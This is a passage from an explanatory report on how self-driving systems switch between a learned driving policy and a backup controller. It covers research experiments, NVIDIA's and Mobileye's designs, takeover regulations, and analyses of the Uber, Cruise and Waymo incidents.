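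They used the second test on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next command would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 metres. That threshold is the sum of a braking distance of 0.2 metres, a safety margin of 0.2 metres and an allowance of 0.01 metres for gaps between sensors. The learned policy gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs five control steps at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the backup cannot take over again immediately.

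After braking, the rover's backup also picks a safe direction at random, turns and drives that way until it has enough space to hand back control. Without this step, the rover could stand in front of an obstacle forever, because nothing about the situation would change. A car that has stopped for the hay bale has the same problem. Its policy is as uncertain as before, so a trust rule would never return control. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest that, once a car has stopped, a remote operator could judge whether the reported object is real.

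### Learning from the takeover

While the backup drives the rover, the learned policy keeps issuing commands that the rover doesn't follow, which engineers call shadow mode. At each step, the program simulates what would have happened if the rover had followed the policy's command. It then updates the network, with a penalty of 20,000 points for a command that would have triggered a takeover and a reward of 10,000 points for reaching the target.

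The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for about 71,000 steps, each of which produced one update to the policy. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without any backup from 1,000 starting positions. Before the updates, it would have triggered a takeover in 100 of these runs and reached the target in 865. After them, it would have triggered a takeover in 8 and reached the target in 970. Continuing the original training for three million steps helped much less, probably because the takeovers concentrated the updates on situations that the policy handled badly.

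The penalty also matters. In a separate pendulum experiment, the researchers trained some policies by replacing each dangerous command with a safe one from the backup, so the policies learned only from the safe commands. These policies issued at least one dangerous command in each of 1,000 test runs, while policies penalized for their own dangerous commands issued none. If a backup corrects a policy during training without a penalty, the policy may therefore be unable to drive safely on its own.

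These experiments were much simpler than driving. The rover's obstacles did not move, and their layout was the same in training and testing. The theory also assumes that both controllers know the full state of the system. Retraining the network on the road would leave a safety limit valid but might invalidate a distrust threshold that engineers calibrated on the old network. They would have to recheck the threshold or hold the updates for a later software release.

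### Planning the return

The system that Luo and colleagues propose uses more computation to decide when to hand back control than when to take over. For the takeover, a network very quickly estimates each controller's speed and chance of collision. They trained it by running each controller in 111,800 short simulations. For the return, the system simulates many possible futures, including changes in weather and traffic and camera failures, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Each decision took 0.94 seconds on average in the standard setting. That would be far too slow for an emergency takeover but is acceptable for a return, because the backup is driving in the meantime.

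The score for each action rewards speed and penalises collisions and repeated switching:

$$R = \alpha_1\,\lambda_{\text{speed}} - \alpha_2\,\lambda_{\text{collision}} - \alpha_3\,\lambda_{\text{switches}}$$

The last term grows with the number of earlier switches and applies only to returns, so it never discourages a takeover. The system also returns control only on main roads, overpasses and motorways, not at junctions or roundabouts or during lane changes. In a separate test, these restrictions made little difference on three of the four tracks.

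The table shows the total number of failed runs across the four tracks, first with working sensors and then with a centre camera that became blocked during the drive and stayed blocked.

| Set-up | Failed runs out of 120, working sensors | Failed runs out of 120, blocked camera |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 32 | 72 |
| Backup alone | 30 | 30 |
| Switch to backup, no return | 31 | 31 |
| Return after looking one step ahead | 3 | 33 |
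| Planned return | 1 | 6 |

With working sensors, allowing the system to return control removed nearly all the failures, because each controller could compensate for the other's weaknesses. With the blocked camera, a short-sighted return was no better than staying with the backup, since it often gave control back to a policy that could no longer drive properly. The planned return did much better. On the motorway track, it also cut the median journey time compared with staying with the backup, from 565 to 362 seconds with working sensors but only from 514 to 492 seconds with the blocked camera. These results come from simulated roads, and the researchers had fitted the models of weather, traffic and failures to the same simulator. The planner could be badly wrong on a road where events follow other patterns.

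### Rapid switching

If the backup takes over and hands back at the same threshold, the two controllers can alternate many times in a few seconds. Suppose the backup takes over whenever the gap to the car in front falls below 43 metres and hands back when it reaches 43 metres again. The backup brakes until the gap is 43.1 metres, the learned policy speeds up, the gap shrinks to 42.9 metres and the backup brakes again. The passengers feel every change, and drivers behind can't tell what the car is going to do. Each switch can also disturb the steering if the controllers plan different paths.

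One solution is to set a stricter threshold for handing back control than for taking over, as with the rover's 0.41 and 0.81 metres. In the car example, the backup might hand back control only when the gap reaches 55 metres. The learned policy could then close the gap by 12 metres before the backup took over again. However, the backup would drive for longer, and in dense traffic the gap may never reach 55 metres because other cars keep moving into it.

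Another fix is a minimum dwell time, like the period T_d for which the delivery robot's backup keeps control after a switch. Engineers need to apply it only to the backup, because keeping the backup in control for two extra seconds usually does little harm, while keeping the learned policy in control for two seconds after a return could cause a crash if a new danger appeared. In the Safety Shell, a channel must wait 2 seconds (20 steps of 0.1 seconds) after the last switch before it can take over merely because it is preferred, but switches for safety can happen at any time.

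A fixed dwell time doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, so it can be too short in a long stretch of roadworks and too long after a false alarm. A planner that chooses when to hand back can adapt to both cases. With working sensors, Luo and colleagues' planner returned control to the learned policy 2.4 times per run on the downtown track, versus 4.5 for the system that looked one step ahead. But too strong a penalty on switching made journeys much slower, because the car stayed with the backup when it no longer needed to.

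### Approving a plan only with a way out

With all of these methods, the learned policy can still reach a place where the backup can't help, unless the monitor has checked the route to safety beforehand. Gatekeeper, described in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), makes that check part of every decision. The program simulates a path that follows the learned policy for a time T_S and then the backup for a time T_B. It approves the path only if every point on it is safe and the path ends in a state where the backup can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. If no path meets both conditions, the backup drives.

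*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) proves that this finite check ensures safety for all later time, because the approved path is safe until its end state and the backup can keep the vehicle in safe states from then on. Fallback-safe control applies the same principle by keeping a landing plan ready for a drone.

An older method, model predictive shielding, checks only one value of T_S, a single control step. Gatekeeper tries many values, up to a chosen limit, and uses the longest safe one. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the learned policy in control in every state where the older method does, and possibly in more. The difference matters because both methods judge safety partly by the backup's path, so they can interrupt a learned policy that would have been safe.

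The one-step check and gatekeeper behave differently at a railway crossing. Suppose a car approaches an open crossing at 20 m/s and needs 25 metres to stop. Its front must not come to rest within a 20-metre stretch, which covers the tracks and allows for the length of the car. When the front is 25 metres from this stretch, the car can still stop just before it. After one more control step of 0.1 seconds, the car will be two metres closer, and braking would leave it on the tracks. The one-step check therefore rejects the learned policy's command, and the backup stops the car at every crossing, even when no train is coming. Gatekeeper also tests a path on which the policy drives for one more second and then the backup brakes. This path ends just beyond the tracks, so the car may cross if the road there is free. If a queue blocks that road, the car stops before the crossing. With a search limit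 of half a second, gatekeeper would also stop the car every time.

The method needs correct predictions and an end state that is actually safe. If engineers count a stationary car in the fast lane as safe, the program will approve paths that end there, and the proof won't mean the car is safe. At the junction, gatekeeper can let the car enter on green only if the car can clear the junction or stop before any conflict. But if the system wrongly predicts that the crossing car will stop, gatekeeper will approve a path that leads to a fatal crash.

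The available braking is also uncertain. If the tyres might allow anything from 4 to 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s must allow 50 metres to stop instead of 25, and gatekeeper will interrupt the policy more often. The car could reduce this uncertainty with a manoeuvre that tests the road's grip, but this takes time and may itself be risky. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends gatekeeper to this choice. The program pairs each exploratory manoeuvre with a backup that continues the journey without exploring, and allows the manoeuvre only if the pair passes the safety check and the extra cost stays within a set budget. Otherwise, the vehicle follows the previously approved plan.

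They demonstrated the method on a quadrotor with uncertain air resistance and a racing car with uncertain tyre grip. For the racing car, the program checks safety on randomly sampled grip values, so the guarantee allows a small, chosen probability of failure. Neither demonstration involved a learned policy in road traffic, where uncertainty about what other drivers will do is usually harder to reduce than uncertainty about tyre grip.

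## What vehicles on public roads do and what their failures show

The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which includes both a learned policy and a backup controller. The learned policy is a large network trained end to end, which turns sensor readings into a path without separate hand-designed steps. The backup, which NVIDIA calls the classical stack, detects objects, predicts their movements and plans a path in steps that engineers can inspect. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA says the network handles the core driving, while the classical stack runs in parallel to provide redundancy and safety guardrails.

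### How NVIDIA chooses between its two stacks

In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how the company's system chooses between a learned network, Alpamayo, and a classical stack. Both run all the time. Alpamayo drives if a "policy and safety evaluator" has very high confidence that it can do so safely in the present situation. Otherwise, control returns to the classical stack, which Huang called simpler and safer. He gave the same reason that underlies Simplex, that engineers can trace what the classical stack does, but nobody can know that the network is perfectly safe without driving it forever.

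It isn't clear which rule NVIDIA's system follows. Huang's condition for using Alpamayo requires both confidence and safety, so the backup would drive if either were missing, as under the either rule. But he then described the return to the classical stack mainly as a response to low confidence, which sounds more like the trust rule. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows checks labeled "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails", a validated plan from the network, and a fallback plan. This would fit the either rule, but the brief doesn't explain how the two checks combine.

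Robohorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a secondhand account of a demonstration, gives a third version. It reports NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq as explaining that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the network's. Comparing two paths this way is closer to the expected-cost view, and a car that does so might follow the network's path around the hay bale even if the network were unsure.

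Huang, the launch announcement and the brief gave no threshold for the switch. They also didn't disclose how often the classical stack drives, how many of its takeovers are necessary or how well it drives after taking over. Academic researchers have disclosed more about their road tests. Vitelli and colleagues reported how much of SafetyNet's road trial the simpler program drove, and the Beijing demonstration came with a comparison against the baseline.

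The best-known independent result for the CLA is its five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. NVIDIA points out that such ratings now cover crash prevention as well as occupant protection. But the rating is not evidence of how well the evaluator chooses between controllers, because a car can brake well for a test dummy and still choose the wrong controller at a junction.

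During a test ride, Huang gave another reason for the second stack, saying of Alpamayo that "we don't know what it can't do" (Hawkins, *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, March 2026). This is a good argument for a backup, but it is also a problem for an evaluator that relies on confidence. A developer who doesn't know where the network fails cannot easily check that the network's confidence drops in those situations. A safety limit would avoid this problem, provided the car detects the danger.

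The more the two stacks share, the more likely they are to fail together. If low sun blinds the front cameras, for example, two different programs that depend on those cameras may both fail. *Mercedes bringt neuen Fahrassistenten in die USA* (2026) reports that the car has about 30 sensors, including ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors. NVIDIA describes redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, but it has not published how often both stacks miss the same object.

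NVIDIA is also working on the trust rule's main weakness, its response to harmless surprises. NVIDIA's safety report describes research on models that predict how a scene will develop, so that a car can switch to fail-safe behaviour only for anomalies that could affect safety. The company says it is exploring this, so the report is not evidence that the CLA can already tell these anomalies from harmless ones.

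Sources conflict on the launch dates. Huang expected the car on US roads in the first quarter of 2026, but the launch announcement gave the end of the year. On 22 October, La Rocco wrote in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that the city-driving system had already started in China and North America and would reach Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026. On 16 November, Stevens (2026) still called the system upcoming in *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, while Rivers (2026) reported in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S.* that hands-free motorway driving was available in the US. The Chinese version uses software from another company, Momenta, so its record would not be evidence about NVIDIA's two stacks.

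Mercedes and NVIDIA plan to use the same arrangement without a supervising driver. eeNews Europe describes an S-Class for robotaxi services that has a learned system and a classical one side by side. Writing about robotaxis in general in June 2026, NVIDIA described surrounding learned models with fixed, rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking. The driver of a CLA may catch a danger that both stacks miss, but nobody in a robotaxi is in a position to do so.

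### Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye

Huang called the CLA the only car with both kinds of stack. Hawkins disputes this, because other companies also combine end-to-end networks with explicit safety rules. He describes Waymo's robotaxis as a hybrid system and Tesla's Full Self-Driving as relying only on end-to-end networks. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that its learned model produces signals for validating the car's planned path, but it didn't specify there when a path fails the check.

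By Hawkins's account, Tesla's main backup is the person in the driver's seat. He reports that Teslas have driven more than 8.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, and he links the system to incidents with 23 injuries and at least two deaths. These figures can only give an accident rate for the network and its drivers together, because nobody knows how many crashes the drivers prevented. The count of incidents may also be incomplete.

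Mobileye's engineers published a more explicit design in 2024, which they call Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system produces an answer, such as a path, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's answer otherwise. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three parts fail. For instance, if the guardian wrongly rejects a good path, there is no harm as long as the fallback's path is also good.

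If each part fails independently with probability p, the probability of a wrong result is:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With p at one in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. If one in 100 of each part's failures came from a cause that affects all three, such as a pedestrian that no sensor detects, that would add about 10 in a million, and shared failures would cause most of the wrong results. Mobileye tries to reduce them by building one perception system on cameras and another on radar and lidar. The arithmetic also depends on a good fallback always being available, which the earlier experiments with backups give reason to doubt.

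### People as the second controller

In the CLA's system, as in Tesla's, the driver may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. Engineers call this level 2. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the car drives within certain limits, such as a mapped city, without needing a person to take over. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a level 2 system returns control to the driver after a failure, while a level 3 or 4 system must keep operating safely and reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state in which the journey ends.

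A supervising driver is both monitor and backup. The driver's great advantage is independence, because a person can notice a pedestrian whom every detector in the car has missed. But the car gives no alarm for a failure it misses, so the driver has to notice the failure without one, perhaps after an hour without having to intervene. In the red-light case, the driver has about two seconds to look, understand and brake.

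Drivers take longer to resume control when they have been reading. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 mph and asked them to take over in non-urgent situations. They took about 2 to 26 seconds (median about 4.6) with no other task, and about 3 to 21 seconds (median about 6) while reading. The longest times partly reflect the lack of urgency, and people would probably react faster to an obvious danger. Still, a system that allowed only the median time would have given half of these drivers too little time to take over.

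Mercedes sells a level 3 system, Drive Pilot, which works on German motorways at up to 95 km/h and gives the driver ten seconds to take over. At top speed, the car travels about 264 metres in that time. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, the system issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car normally decelerates at no more than 4 m/s².

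From 95 km/h, braking at this rate takes another 6.6 seconds and 87 metres. The whole sequence takes almost 17 seconds and about 350 metres. This works when the system can detect that its permitted stretch of motorway ends in half a kilometre, so a level 3 driver can be the backup for conditions that are foreseeable. It is far too slow when another car suddenly cuts in, and the car still needs a second controller to handle such emergencies without the driver.

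The same forum adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global rules of this kind. They consist of a UN regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the UN regulation is number 185, and the last amendments in June still changed its fallback requirements.

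The new rules rely more on a safety case than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a manufacturer's argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers need a safety management system, and GlobalAutoRegs mentions monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. This approach allows either a distrust alarm or a fixed safety limit, but the manufacturer has to justify its choice.

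A draft amendment of May 2026 also changed the wording about stopping. In one table, it replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The new term is weaker, since a car stopped in a live lane may have reduced its risk without minimising it.

### Tempe, 2018: waiting to be sure

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross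 the car's path.

The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but was programmed to delay its response for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over. When the second ended, the system determined that it could no longer avoid a collision. It sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the journey and started braking only after the car had hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

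A rough calculation shows how much the delay raised the impact speed. When the system recognised the danger, the car was travelling at about 19 m/s and had about 22 metres left. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 26 metres to stop, so the last safe intervention time for braking alone had already passed. But if the brakes had responded within 0.3 seconds and then slowed the car at that rate, the impact speed would have been about 26 mph instead of 39. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive at the lower speed.

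The Tempe crash shows what can happen when a system doesn't act on an alarm until it is too late. It also shows how two backups can weaken each other. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly to avoid conflicts between the two, and relied on the operator instead. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17.

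Waiting can still be useful. Argus avoided many needless takeovers by waiting for repeated alarms. However, a system can safely wait only while it still has time to act afterwards. Uber's delay had a fixed length, whereas the Safety Shell's permitted delay shrinks to zero as the last safe intervention time approaches. One crash cannot show how many needless emergency stops Uber's delay had prevented, or whether any of those stops would have injured someone.

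### San Francisco, 2023: a backup that moved

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

In its recall report to the US road safety regulator the following month, Cruise explained the second movement. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this response.

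Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, since a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Here, a manoeuvre that designers had intended to reduce risk created the danger. Under the expected-cost rule, the probability q that the backup would cause harm was very high, but the system acted as if it were low. Better detection of when to distrust the learned policy would not have helped, because the car had already stopped.

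The mistake also came from a shared failure, because the software needed to know where the pedestrian was to choose between stopping and pulling over, and it had misjudged the collision. Checking the pull-over path would have helped only if the check had used evidence of a person under the car, for example from a separate sensor. Without such a sensor, it is safer for a car that has hit a person to stay still until somebody has looked. This rule has drawbacks, and the crash does not show how often pulling over has protected passengers or other road users.

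### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests

Waymo's cars can get help from a person outside the vehicle. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of agents who respond to the driving software's queries in certain situations. According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, an agent gets live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors have detected. The agent gives advice, but the software still does the driving. This arrangement requires a data connection, an available agent and a suitable place for the car to wait.

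On 20 December 2025, a power cut left almost a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

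The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports from a later hearing that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised and said the same surge in requests had slowed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

A request for confirmation is a trust rule with a person as the backup, and it works well as long as requests are rare and unrelated. Suppose, for example, that 20 agents each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an agent.

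The backup has become much worse, even though each agent may be as careful as before. In the expected-cost rule, the cost of a switch, d, depends on how many other cars are switching at the same moment, so a threshold that is right for one car on an ordinary day can be wrong for a whole fleet in a power cut. Developers could miss this if they test one car at a time.

Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in stages. It later began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment. The change makes sense if most of the requests were false alarms, but Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, the waiting times or how often an agent's answer changed what the car did.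 If agents had corrected one car in 1,000, most requests would have been needless, but removing them all might still allow some dangerous crossings.

This episode shows the harm from false alarms and slow help more clearly than the other two cases, but it does not give a rate for either. The figure of 7,000 crossings counts only successes, so it does not show how often the arrangement failed without the number of attempts and the length of each delay.

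### Why disengagement counts do not rank the rules

California has long required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when the automated system stops driving because of a failure or because a test driver has to take over for safety. The number of disengagements per mile depends on the policy, the monitor, the test driver and the route, so the company with the lowest rate is not necessarily the safest.

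Suppose two cars each produce 10 dangerous plans in 100,000 miles. The first car's monitor hands over to the driver 100 times and catches 9 of the dangerous plans. The second car's monitor hands over 10 times and catches 5. The second car has a tenth of the disengagements but misses five dangerous plans instead of one. If its driver is slow to notice those five, they may appear in the crash reports and not in the disengagement figures.

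Many of the relevant switches would not appear in the count either. When the CLA's evaluator passes control from Alpamayo to the classical stack, the automated system is still driving. The CLA also lets the driver adjust the steering without switching the system off, so a driver could correct a bad path without a disengagement. A remote agent who confirms a car's plan does not take over the driving.

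Comparisons between companies have the same problem. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that its system and Tesla's had similar numbers of driver takeovers in tests, with each sometimes doing better. Without the routes, distances and reasons for each takeover, these results give little information about either design. Huang's filmed ride had no takeovers, but his head of automotive invites him only when confident in the system. Even a randomly chosen hour without a takeover would be compatible with a true rate of up to three an hour.

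To compare the rules, developers would need a record of each switch that includes both controllers' plans, the alarm values and the latest time at which intervention would have been safe. They could then simulate what the other controller would have done, though they would need to check the simulations against real outcomes. They would also need to examine a random sample of moments without an alarm, because they would otherwise discover missed failures only after a crash or a near miss. For remote help, the important figures are the number of requests per mile, the longest waiting times and the share of answers that changed the car's plan.

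The most direct test would be to randomly assign different rules to cars of the same model on the same roads, within a range that developers already have good reason to consider safe. This would take a lot of driving. In the invented example with two alarms and the safer backup, the either rule led to 2.5 harms per 10,000 encounters and the both rule to 3.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 470,000 encounters under each rule. Less serious events, such as hard braking or blocked junctions, are more common, so a test could detect differences in them sooner, but a rule that reduces hard braking may still lead to more crashes.
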